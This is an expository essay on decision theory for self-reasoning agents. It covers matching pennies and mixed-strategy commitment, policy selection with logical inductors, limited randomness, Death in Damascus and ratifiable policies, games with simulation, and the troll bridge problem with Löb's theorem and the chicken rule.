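In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent can gain by letting its partner foresee its policy, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In matching pennies, whatever one player wins, the other loses, so an opponent will use any forecast of the agent's move against the agent.

### A visible choice and a hidden toss

Each player puts down a coin showing heads or tails. The agent wins if the coins differ, and the opponent wins if they match. The agent gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The opponent's payoff is the negative of the agent's, so the game is zero-sum.

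If the opponent knows which side the agent will show, it shows the same side and the agent gets 0. If the agent announces only its probability of showing heads, the opponent's best reply is to show the more likely side, so the agent wins only when it shows the less likely one. An agent that announces 90 percent heads wins 10 percent of the time. An agent that announces 50 percent wins half the time whatever the opponent does, so it loses nothing by announcing the probability, as long as the opponent can't see which side the coin flip picks.

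This is a case of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers all two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. A mixed strategy picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. By the theorem, a player who has to announce a mixed strategy first can guarantee itself as much as it would get if the opponent had to announce first. In matching pennies, that amount is 1/2.

Outside zero-sum games, announcing a mixed strategy can be an advantage. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, studied games in which one player, the leader, commits to a mixed strategy and the other chooses a best reply. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, the leader's payoff is unique and at least as high as any that player could get in a Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. The journal version, *Leadership games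 with convex strategy sets* (2010), extends the analysis to a wider class of games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader gains only if it can commit to a response, as NicerBot does, instead of a fixed mixture.

These results assume that the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out that committing to a mixed strategy differs from randomly choosing a single action to commit to, because the follower then sees the chosen action before moving. An agent that tosses its coin first and then announces "heads" gets 0, even though it shows heads half the time.

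An agent that uses policy selection could randomize at two points. It could choose at random between the policies "show heads" and "show tails" when it selects its policy, but an opponent who has run the market for slightly longer would see which policy the agent chose. Or it could select the policy "toss a coin when it is time to move, and show the result". The opponent would then foresee the policy but would still have to guess the move.

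### What exploring over actions misses

An agent that explores over single actions doesn't find this policy. If its exploration is predictable, it learns that it gets 0 whether it shows heads or tails. As a reply to *Predictable Exploration* explains, this kind of experience is enough to learn equilibria in which each player takes a definite action, but it contains no information about mixtures of actions.

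Now suppose the opponent can foresee every move except the exploratory ones, and the agent explores on 1 percent of days by showing the side it would otherwise reject. It loses whenever it acts on its expected utilities and wins whenever it explores, so it gets 0.01 on average. If it explored on half the days, it would be playing the best mixture. But the designer fixes the exploration rate, and the agent only compares heads with tails.

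Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, examined an unequal version of the game in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*. The agent gets a small consolation payment if both coins show heads. With a payment of 0.1, the agent's payoffs are as follows, and the opponent again gets the negative of each:

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | 0.1 | 1 |
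| Agent shows tails | 1 | 0 |

If the agent shows heads with probability p, it expects 0.1p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p against an opponent who shows heads, and p against one who shows tails. An opponent who knows p will show whichever side gives the agent less.

| Agent's probability of heads | Payoff if opponent shows heads | Payoff if opponent shows tails | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
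| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The guarantee is highest where the two payoffs are equal, at p = 1/1.9. The agent then gets about 0.53 whatever the opponent does.

Appel's agent is a logical inductor that chooses the action with the highest expected utility and sometimes explores. Its opponent is a much stronger inductor that can simulate the comparison of expected utilities but not the exploration. At first the agent might show heads every day and get 0.1. When it explores by showing tails, the opponent still shows heads, so the agent gets 1 and tails begins to look better. The agent then chooses tails deliberately, but the opponent predicts this and the agent gets 0. Its average for tails falls each time this happens, until it drops below 0.1 and the agent goes back to heads. The next successful exploration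 starts the cycle again.

In the long run, tails must average about 0.1, so for each time the agent explores into tails and wins, it deliberately chooses tails and gets nothing about nine times. If it explores into tails once in 1,000 days, it earns a total of 99 from showing heads on about 990 days, 1 from the exploration day, and nothing from the other nine. Its average is 0.1, less than a fifth of what the best mixture guarantees. As exploration becomes rarer, the agent shows heads almost every day.

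The agent's probabilities are accurate throughout. It expects the opponent to show tails about 90 percent of the time if it shows tails itself, and almost never if it shows heads. Appel's post proves that inductors of similar strength settle into correlated equilibria, but only when an agent's own move doesn't change its forecast of the other player's move. In this game, it does.

Exploring over policies can solve the problem, because "show heads with probability 1/1.9" is then one of the options the agent tries. This policy should be easy for the early market to evaluate because, unlike NicerBot, whose value depends on how its partner reacts, it earns the same against every opponent as long as the toss stays hidden.

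It also earns no more than that against a weak opponent. If the opponent always shows heads, the mixture gets 0.53, while showing tails would get 1. A policy that could earn more is to show the opposite side whenever the late market gives one of the opponent's moves a probability of at least 95 percent, and to mix otherwise. A stronger opponent could try to exploit this by looking predictable and then switching. But a logical inductor's prices match the frequencies in the long run, so switching could work on only about one such day in twenty, and the opponent would lose on the others.

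### Appel's principle

In a reply to *Predictable Exploration*, Appel proposed a principle that covers both matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma. A policy of the form "compute X, then respond to the result" links the agent's behaviour to X. FairBot and NicerBot are examples, since each cooperates if it finds that the other player will. A policy can also break such a link, either by computing a forecast and doing the opposite or by consulting something the forecaster can't predict. Appel recommends predictably choosing a policy that forms the links that help the agent and breaks the ones that harm it.

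Exploration and the chicken rule break every link they can between an agent's action and predictions of it, which suits the agent in matching pennies but not in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that always makes itself easy to predict does badly in matching pennies instead.

The agent can follow this principle without hiding its policy. In Appel's words, "predictably choosing a hard-to-predict policy is hard-to-predict". The opponent in matching pennies can know that the agent chose the 50/50 mixture, know why, and even have been certain of the choice in advance, without knowing which side the coin will show.

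How to break a tie depends on which player can compute more. If the agent can simulate the opponent's forecast, it can do the opposite of what the opponent expects and win every round. This fails against an opponent who can simulate the agent, because the opponent also foresees the switch. The agent can then win at best half the time, and only if it has a coin that the opponent can't predict.

Appel saw a difficulty with the principle. To choose well, the agent has to know what would happen under each pattern of ties, but the usual way to learn this is to act unpredictably, which breaks the ties it wants to learn about. One reply was to apply the chicken rule again one level up, to the choice of policy. The same problems would probably return there, but repeating the step as many times as the agent can might be the best option. Policy selection takes the step once, by exploring over policies.

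### Where a coin could come from

The agents in this literature are deterministic programs, so they need a substitute for a coin. Policy selection already uses one to explore. It is a statement about its own market price, and the market can't predict whether it is true. To show heads with probability 0.526, the agent can use the statement "this statement's price is below 52.6 cents", which is true in about 52.6 percent of cases. The result depends on which price the statement refers to.

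In the earlier example, the agent selected its policy after 19 steps and acted after 1,000,000, so it could use a later market price against a predictor who stopped at 1,000. The same price fails against an opponent who runs the market for 10,000,000 steps.

| Source of the toss | Opponent with 1,000 steps | Opponent with 10,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Price at step 19 | Sees the result | Sees the result |
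| Price at step 1,000,000 | Has to guess | Sees the result |
| Physical randomness | Has to guess | Has to guess |

Adding steps to the agent's market only increases the computing an opponent needs to predict the agent. Any deterministic agent must fix its action after some finite amount of computing, and an opponent with the agent's source code and enough additional time can carry out the same computation. In the unequal game, the best a deterministic agent can do against such an opponent is show heads and get 0.1. So the agent in Appel's example makes the best choice available to a program without a hidden coin. Policy selection can improve on it only if the opponent is weaker than the late market or if the agent has randomness from outside its own computation.

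Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, calculated how much randomness a player needs. Playing 50/50 takes one random bit per round. Suppose the agent has to generate its moves for 100 rounds from only 20 random bits. The opponent knows the agent's program and has unlimited computing power, so it can list all 2²⁰ (about a million) ways the game could go. In each round, it shows the side that the agent would show in most of the remaining possibilities, then crosses out those that don't match the agent's actual move.

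Each time the opponent guesses wrong, it crosses out at least half of the list, so it can guess wrong at most 20 times. Budinich and Fortnow proved that the opponent can win at least 90 of the 100 rounds on average, the same number it would win if the agent tossed a fair coin in 20 rounds and lost the other 80. The agent's average payoff is therefore at most 0.1 instead of 0.5.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the result to every two-player zero-sum game in which equilibrium play needs randomness, showing that the number of random bits must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They also found that a fixed number of random bits is enough for an equilibrium of the repeated game, however long it lasts, if each player has some equilibrium of the original game with a higher payoff than the minimum the others can hold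 it to. The players can then deter each other from deviating by threatening to end a beneficial arrangement, which is impossible when one player's gain is the other's loss.

An opponent with less computing power can't go through the whole list. If both players' computing time is limited to a polynomial in n, a player can use a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time program can tell from a random one. Budinich and Fortnow proved that the number of random bits needed for an approximate equilibrium can then grow as slowly as any fixed positive power of n, such as its square root, if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they exist.

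They also found that computing time can replace some of the randomness. Under plausible assumptions, a player that can compute for longer than its opponent needs only a number of random bits proportional to log n. An agent that uses prices from its late market against a weaker opponent relies on a similar advantage.

A pseudorandom generator doesn't help an agent whose opponent has a complete copy of it, including the seed, because the opponent can run the generator instead of having to break it. The agent needs at least a seed that isn't in the copy, and against an opponent with unlimited computing power it needs a fresh random bit for every toss. Physical randomness, such as the output of a quantum device, could provide both, as long as the opponent can't observe the device before moving.

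### Death in Damascus and ratifiable policies

Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, is a close relative of matching pennies. Death will come for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He has already gone to the city where he predicts you will be, and you will die if you are there too. Whichever city you choose, you then have reason to think Death is there and to wish you had chosen the other.

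In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) used the problem to study how learning agents behave when their environment responds to their policy. In their version, Death knows the probability with which you choose each city and picks his own city with the same probabilities. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If you choose Damascus with probability p, your expected payoff is 20p(1 − p). This is 0 if you always choose the same city, 1.8 at p = 0.9, and 5 at p = 0.5, the best policy.

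Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. The 50/50 policy in Death in Damascus is ratifiable because it makes both cities equally dangerous. Always staying in Damascus is not ratifiable, because Death will be there and fleeing would be better.

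The main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable policy. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes the action with the highest estimated value almost every time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Suppose the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action. Its estimates would eventually show that the action was worse, and it would stop taking that action, so its policy wouldn't have settled.

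Ratifiable policies aren't always the best ones. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box holds 10 equals the probability that the agent one-boxes, and the other box holds 5. Under any policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that settles on a policy will therefore two-box and get 5, although a policy of one-boxing would get 10.

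This conflicts with Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner will converge to one-boxing in the repeated problem. The conflict disappears if the predictor foresees the action itself, even when the learner is exploring. The learner then gets 10 each time it takes one box and 5 each time it takes both, so it learns to take one. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of the problem have such a predictor. In their version, the predictor knows only the probability of each action, because they think a program can randomise in ways its environment can't foresee.

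In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is also the best one, but a learner may still fail to reach it. A common type of learner, called ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value, except when it explores, which it does with a small probability. It never mixes 50/50, so it can't settle on the only policy the theorem allows, and it keeps switching between cities.

On any given day, an ε-greedy learner's policy is almost a definite choice of city, and Death knows which one, so the learner's average reward goes to 0 as its exploration becomes rarer. Its switching can look like mixing because it might spend half its days in each city over the long run. The 50/50 policy also spends half its days in each city, but it earns 5.

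Bell and colleagues also proved that if a learner that switches in this way takes several actions with stable long-run frequencies, those actions must all earn the same amount when the learner takes them predictably. Predictable heads earns 0.1 in the unequal game and predictable tails earns 0, so a learner with stable frequencies can't divide its time between them. A companion theorem rules out tails as the usual choice, provided exploration isn't concentrated on unusual days, so only heads remains. These theorems concern reinforcement learners and don't use market prices, but they lead to the same behaviour that Appel described for a logical inductor.

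Another common type of learner, called softmax, can reach a mixture. It gives every action some probability, which rises smoothly with the action's estimated value, and it gradually becomes more decisive. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of about 6.7. Always going there would yield 5. The team varied how quickly the learners became decisive, testing many speeds with at least 20,000 simulations each. The learners reliably found the mixture if they became decisive slowly enough.

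This does not work in every problem. Bell and colleagues constructed one with three actions in which equal mixing is the only ratifiable policy, but a learner that comes close to it tends to move away. They proved that softmax learners almost surely never settle on that policy. They suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities. In their simulations of that game, ε-greedy learners moved from one action to another in cycles that kept getting longer.

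Softmax learners assign values to actions and reach a mixture only if their adjustments happen to lead there. Policy selection assigns a value to the mixture itself, so it doesn't depend on such adjustments and isn't restricted to ratifiable policies. However, the policies it considers must include the right mixture or one close to it.

### Opponents who pay to look

Real forecasts take effort, so an opponent has to decide whether a forecast is worth making. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds this decision to ordinary games. One player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do, including the results of any random choices. The simulator then plays a best reply.

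In matching pennies, the opponent loses 1/2 on average if it can't foresee the toss and nothing if it can. It therefore always simulates the agent if doing so costs less than 1/2, which leaves the agent with 0, and never does if it costs more, which leaves the agent with its usual 1/2. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in every zero-sum game, whatever the cost, the option to simulate never helps the simulated player or hurts the simulator.

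Letting both players watch the simulation makes no difference in matching pennies. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the same three researchers studied players who together observe a simulation of their own game, in which the simulated players may observe a further simulation, and so on. They proved that this setup is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, so the players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it can guarantee itself. In matching pennies, the only such outcome is that each player wins half the time.

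Simulation can help both players when a lack of trust would otherwise keep them from cooperating. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice can let a company's AI system manage her savings. If the system cooperates, each side gains 25,000 dollars, but the company could have told it to steal the money. Without simulation, Alice walks away and both get nothing. If she can pay 7,000 dollars to simulate the system and find out what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the company has a 7 percent chance of telling it to steal. Alice then gains 16,250 dollars on average and the company gains 25,000.

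A hidden coin can destroy this arrangement. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, assumed that the simulator learns only the other player's probabilities. Their trust game pays 20 to each player if Alice trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. The same reasoning takes him down to five sixths, where Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot is

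(5/6) × 20 − (1/6) × 100 = 0

At that point Alice can't recover the cost of simulating the robot, so she doesn't simulate it, and without that check she walks away. Randomness that the other player can't foresee would protect Bob in matching pennies, but here it prevents him from making a promise that Alice has any reason to check.

Alice can restore some cooperation if she can trust the robot partially. Under partial trust, she and Bob each gain 10 if the robot cooperates, and she loses 25 to Bob if it defects. If Bob lowers the robot's rate of cooperation below about 88 percent, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust, and Bob loses more from her switch than he gains from the extra defections. He therefore keeps the rate at about 88 percent, and Alice still makes a profit. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues proved that partial trust works this way in a general class of games with several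 levels of trust, if full trust is valuable enough to the player in Bob's position.

Some games require an agent to be predictable in one respect and unpredictable in another. In an example from the 2023 paper, two people can start a business that would earn each 100. The second partner would protect their share with a four-letter password. The first could try to guess it and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to prison, so without simulation they cooperate. If the first partner can easily simulate the second and learn the password, the second expects the theft and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. If simulation reveals only the probabilities of the second partner's choices, the second can pick the password at random. The first can then predict that the second will cooperate but can't predict the password, and the business goes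 ahead.

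## The troll bridge

The predictor in the troll bridge problem responds to an agent's reasons, whereas those in the earlier problems respond to what the agent will do or how likely it is to do it. The agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and staying has a utility of 0. A troll under the bridge destroys it while the agent is crossing, for a utility of −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a fault in its logic.

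Several kinds of agent that reason about themselves can prove that the bridge will explode if they cross, so they don't cross, even though it looks as if a sensible agent could just walk across. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with all the results. What counts as a bad reason varies with the agent. To criticise a decision theory, Demski picks a reason that its own supporters would call bad.

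### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

The problem grew out of a remedy for an older one. Suppose an agent chooses between 5 dollars and 10 dollars by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA). It takes the 5 if it can prove the following statement, S, and otherwise takes the 10:

S: If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0.

This leads the agent to take the 5, even though it does so only after proving that the 5 is better. Suppose PA proves S. The agent then takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. All of this follows in PA from the agent's code, so PA proves that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S, and the agent takes the 5.

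This is a spurious proof. The agent rejects the 10 because of a statement that is true only because the agent rejects the 10.

The chicken rule blocks such proofs by making the agent take any action it has proved it won't take. PA can prove that the 10 is worth 10, because the problem defines it that way. If PA also proved S, the 10 would have to be worth both 10 and 0, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take it. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the 10, and S would be false. A proof of S no longer makes S true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

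If PA is consistent, the chicken rule never comes into effect. If PA proved that the agent won't take an action, the agent would take it, and PA could then prove that too, contradicting the first proof. But the agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't rule out that it will one day act on the chicken rule, and the troll exploits this.

### The proof-based agent

The proof-based agent in *Troll Bridge* goes through the possible utilities from highest to lowest. For each one, it looks for a proof in PA that crossing brings that utility, then for a proof that staying does, and it takes the first action it finds a proof for. This search has the same effect as a chicken rule, because a proof that the agent doesn't cross would also give it a proof that crossing brings 10.

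In this version, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent can always prove that staying brings 0. It therefore crosses only if PA proves that crossing brings 10 or that crossing brings 0.
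3. Both of these conflict with C, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". This proof is enough to make the agent cross, and PA can check that the proof exists, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA has now proved a contradiction, so it is inconsistent. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent's utility is −10.
6. So if PA proves C, then C is true.
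7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The first six lines show only what would follow if C had a proof. The last line applies Löb's theorem to this result to get an actual proof of C. The agent finds that proof and the proof that staying brings 0, so it stays.

Demski's original version first supposes that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem within that supposition. A commenter, Stuart, noticed that this isn't valid in general, because the theorem requires PA to prove "if P is provable, then P" outright. If deriving this from an assumption were enough, we could assume within PA that PA is consistent, apply the theorem with "0 = 1" as P, and derive "0 = 1". PA would then prove its own inconsistency. The order used above, which Demski also uses for his later versions, avoids the problem.

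Demski objects to the agent's reasoning in this version, but not to its decision. An agent that acts only on proofs can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on PA being consistent, because it can't prove that PA is consistent. But the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would explode. It also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

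### Reasoning from effect to cause

Eisenstat presented his first version, which had no troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He used it to refute a proposal by Garrabrant about what would happen if a program returned something other than its actual output. Roughly, Garrabrant's idea was to assume the different output and see which statements then have short proofs.

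In Eisenstat's example, action 1 gives the agent 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 gives it 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 gives 10, and otherwise takes action 2. As at the bridge, PA proves that the agent gets the worst outcome if it takes action 1, and PA doesn't prove that it gets 10. By Garrabrant's criterion, the agent would therefore get 0 if it took action 1, and PA would be inconsistent.

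Limiting the length of the agent's proofs doesn't help. If the agent searches proofs of up to n characters, the proof that action 1 brings 0 has a length roughly proportional to log n. Any proof that action 1 brings 10 must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1. The shorter proof therefore still gives the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed another way to measure the distance between statements by proof length, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

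Eisenstat traced the fault to one step, which corresponds to line 2 of the proof above. In that step, the agent's action is used to infer the proof search that must have caused it. The inference is valid, but people don't think this way about what an action would bring about. In a causal diagram, one would cut the links from the action to its causes and follow only the links to its effects. Eisenstat concluded that nobody yet had a good equivalent of this cut for logic.

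The smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, involves a similar mistake. In this story, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. An evidential agent that would enjoy smoking may refuse to smoke because smoking is evidence of the lesion. At the bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would cause both the crossing and the explosion. Demski now thinks of the troll bridge as "the real smoking lesion".

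### An explosion that costs almost nothing

An agent that works with probabilities doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe, so one might expect it to cross if it thinks PA is probably consistent.

Suppose the agent's probabilities respect logic, so that it is certain of whatever Peano arithmetic (PA) proves. It can't calculate an expected utility for an action with probability 0, so it needs a chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays if there is a tie. If the chicken rule makes the agent cross, the troll destroys the bridge.

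1. Suppose again that PA proves C and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent is certain of C, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing had the higher expected utility.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll destroys the bridge.
4. So if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The agent is now certain that crossing brings −10, so it stays.

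An agent that weighed the risk would decide differently. Let p be its probability that, if it crosses, the troll destroys the bridge. The expected utility of crossing is 10(1 − p) − 10p, so it should cross if p is less than 1/2. If the utility of an explosion were −0.000001 instead of −10, it should cross if p is less than about 0.9999999.

But the proof works for any loss, however small, because line 2 only requires an explosion to be worse than staying. If the loss is 0.000001, the agent is certain that crossing would lead to that loss, and it gives up 10 to avoid it. Demski considers this a plain mistake, but he can understand the proof-based agent's decision.

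The agent stays when there is a tie. If it crossed instead, the proof would work again if the troll also destroyed the bridge after a tie. Stuart raised a similar point about what the proof-based agent does when its search finds nothing. Demski proposed the same kind of change to the troll in that case, though he hadn't checked that proof in detail. He added that an agent whose sensible behavior depended on its default action would be worrying anyway.

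Real agents don't know everything that follows from their axioms. Andrew Jacob Sauer objected that an agent with logical uncertainty could cross because a rule of thumb gives it, say, a 99 percent chance of getting 10. Demski replied that such an agent still has to believe the proofs it finds, and that it will eventually find this one. A commenter later pointed out that an agent with a limited proof search can't prove everything PA proves, so the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski thought that Critch's version for proofs of limited length could be used instead, with some extra assumptions that are needed because nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof.

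Such an agent can't cross the bridge if it has a chicken rule, but without one it can be misled by spurious proofs, which Demski says are much more common than trolls.

### A troll that punishes exploration

If the agent occasionally crossed at random, it seems that it should find out that the bridge is safe. But random exploration is also a reason to cross other than that crossing is a good idea, so the troll can treat it as a bad reason. Demski regards exploration and the chicken rule as versions of the same thing:

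| Rule | When the agent takes an action it would otherwise reject |
|---|---|
| Chicken rule for proofs | It has proved that it won't take the action |
| Chicken rule for probabilities | Its probability of taking the action is 0 |
| Chicken rule with a threshold | Its probability of taking the action is below ε |
| Random exploration | A random event with probability ε occurs |

Garrabrant gave his agent the third rule in the 5-and-10 problem. The chicken rule lets an agent reason sensibly about every action, and exploration gives it experience of each one.

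Suppose the agent faces the bridge every day, and the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses to explore or if PA is inconsistent. The proof is almost the same as before. If PA proves that crossing is bad and the agent crosses anyway, then either the agent is exploring or PA is inconsistent, and the troll destroys the bridge in both cases. So by Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing is bad.

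An agent that uses a logical inductor doesn't know this proof at first, so it may cross safely for a long time. Suppose it explores on 2 percent of days, when it tosses a coin to decide whether to cross, and crosses on all the other days. It gets 10 on 98 percent of days and −10 on 1 percent, for an average of 9.7. Demski says, without giving the details of this case, that the agent eventually finds the proof and stops crossing except when it explores. Its average then falls to −0.1. Every crossing now ends in an explosion, so the agent's new experience supports the belief that made it stop.

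*Musings on Exploration* objects that this version is unfair because a troll can do the same to almost any agent that learns. Some learning agents act randomly at times, and the troll can strike whenever they do. Others give extra credit to actions that would provide information, and the troll can strike whenever that credit is high. People might fail too, if the troll struck whenever they thought, "I feel like doing something unusual." Randomised experiments greatly help an agent learn what causes what, and this troll punishes agents for running them. *Musings on Exploration* concludes that we shouldn't expect any agent to do well here.

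The post suggested only one exception, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, and then does what would be best if that hypothesis were true. One reader pointed out in a reply that this method is random too. The post's author agreed that a troll could target it by striking whenever the agent crosses without ranking crossing as its best action.

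Demski answers that punishing exploration isn't enough to make a true troll bridge. A simple reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs can get across if it starts out optimistic. It crosses deliberately, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Only a pessimistic learner gets stuck. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes two tests for a true troll bridge. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs are, and there must still be a sense in which it could cross safely if it tried. A troll could stop every reinforcement learner by punishing any crossing by an agent with no record of earlier successes. But no agent could ever build such a record, so this troll passes the first test and fails the second.

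The unfairness objection therefore works against a troll that only interferes with learning. It doesn't explain why an agent with a long record of safe crossings would stop crossing because of a proof.

### Policy selection at the bridge

Policy selection also explores, and anyone who runs the market slightly past step f(n) can tell when it is exploring. This predictability helps the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor, but here it lets the troll recognise exploration and destroy the bridge.

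If the early market begins with a low opinion of crossing, the agent crosses only when it explores, and every explosion seems to confirm that opinion. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski argues that a good opinion doesn't help for long either. His sketch, which he again credits mainly to Eisenstat, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that by step f(n), the market has received a proof that crossing in decision n leads to an explosion.
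2. Suppose the agent crosses in decision n anyway. Either it is exploring, or the early market expected more from crossing than from staying.
3. If n is large enough, the early prices are close to consistent with the proof, so the market can't have expected more from crossing.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring, and the troll destroys the bridge.
5. So for large enough n, if there is a proof by step f(n) that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to an explosion.
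6. By Löb's theorem, the agent concludes that crossing leads to an explosion for all large enough n.
7. The early market can tell whether n is large enough by checking how consistent its own prices are on questions of this kind. If they are consistent enough, it expects less from crossing, and the agent stays except when it explores.

Demski said that he hadn't checked the sketch in detail but was fairly sure that policy selection doesn't solve the problem.

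Demski argues that making f grow more slowly only delays the agent's refusal to cross. As long as f keeps growing, the early market eventually runs for enough steps to find the proof. Suppose the proof appears after 40 steps. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent stops crossing at about decision number 2⁴⁰, or roughly a trillion. If f(n) is the logarithm of that logarithm, it stops at a decision whose number has about 330 billion digits.

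In Agent Simulates Predictor, a slow enough f solves the problem permanently. The predictor runs its market for g(n) steps, so the calculation that the early market must not finish gets longer as n grows, and f(n) can always stay too small to complete it. The argument against crossing, however, covers all large n at once, and its length stays the same. An f that stopped growing at 39 would avoid it, but the agent would then have to choose every policy with a market that had run for only 39 steps, and policy selection works for large n only if the early market keeps improving.

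Paul Christiano commented that he didn't believe the argument, though he hadn't thought about it very carefully. He thought the weak points were the phrase "large enough" and the use of Löb's theorem. He suggested testing the argument on a case where a trader with 90 percent of the market's initial money really wanted the agent to cross.

Such a trader could make line 3 fail. If it can keep the expected utility of crossing high despite a proof that crossing is bad, the agent crosses deliberately and the troll leaves the bridge alone. The trader's bets then pay off, so it need not run out of money. The proof would not make crossing bad, so the argument could not apply Löb's theorem.

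Demski replied that it depends on how the market handles proofs. In some logical inductors, the price of a statement jumps to a dollar as soon as a proof appears. If the market receives a proof that crossing is bad, the wealthy trader loses its money at once, which supports line 3. In others, the price rises towards a dollar quickly but not instantly. Demski would be surprised if this changed the result much, but he could see how it might block the proof. He agreed that someone should check this more thoroughly.

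A reply to *Musings on Exploration* mentions a related gap that Eisenstat had noticed. Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "PA proves P" with "P has a probability of at least 95 percent". The theorem's proof repeatedly combines two provable statements to get a third. If two statements are each 95 percent likely, the third may be only 90 percent likely, so this step can fail. An agent that relied only on high probabilities, never on certainty, might therefore avoid the argument.

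Demski considers this kind of escape unprincipled. An agent whose beliefs depart slightly from its proofs may cross, but it could improve those beliefs by following its proofs more closely, and then it would stop crossing. He wants an agent that gives every proved statement a probability of 1 and still crosses.

### Is it irrational to refuse?

Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent was right. One described its reasoning roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would explode, and I shouldn't cross.

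Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would make a mistake before the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. But a player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding whether only a poor player would make it.

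The commenter replied that a player who isn't sure of the checkmate may sensibly distrust queen sacrifices, and that someone who has been playing badly all day should avoid moves that require skill. Demski conceded both points but still objected to circular cases, in which a player expects to blunder after a move only because the move looks foolish, and it looks foolish only because of the expected blunders. He could see the proof-based agent as reasonable, since it never takes risks and can't know that crossing is safe. He didn't think this defence worked for the probabilistic agent, which could take a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish.

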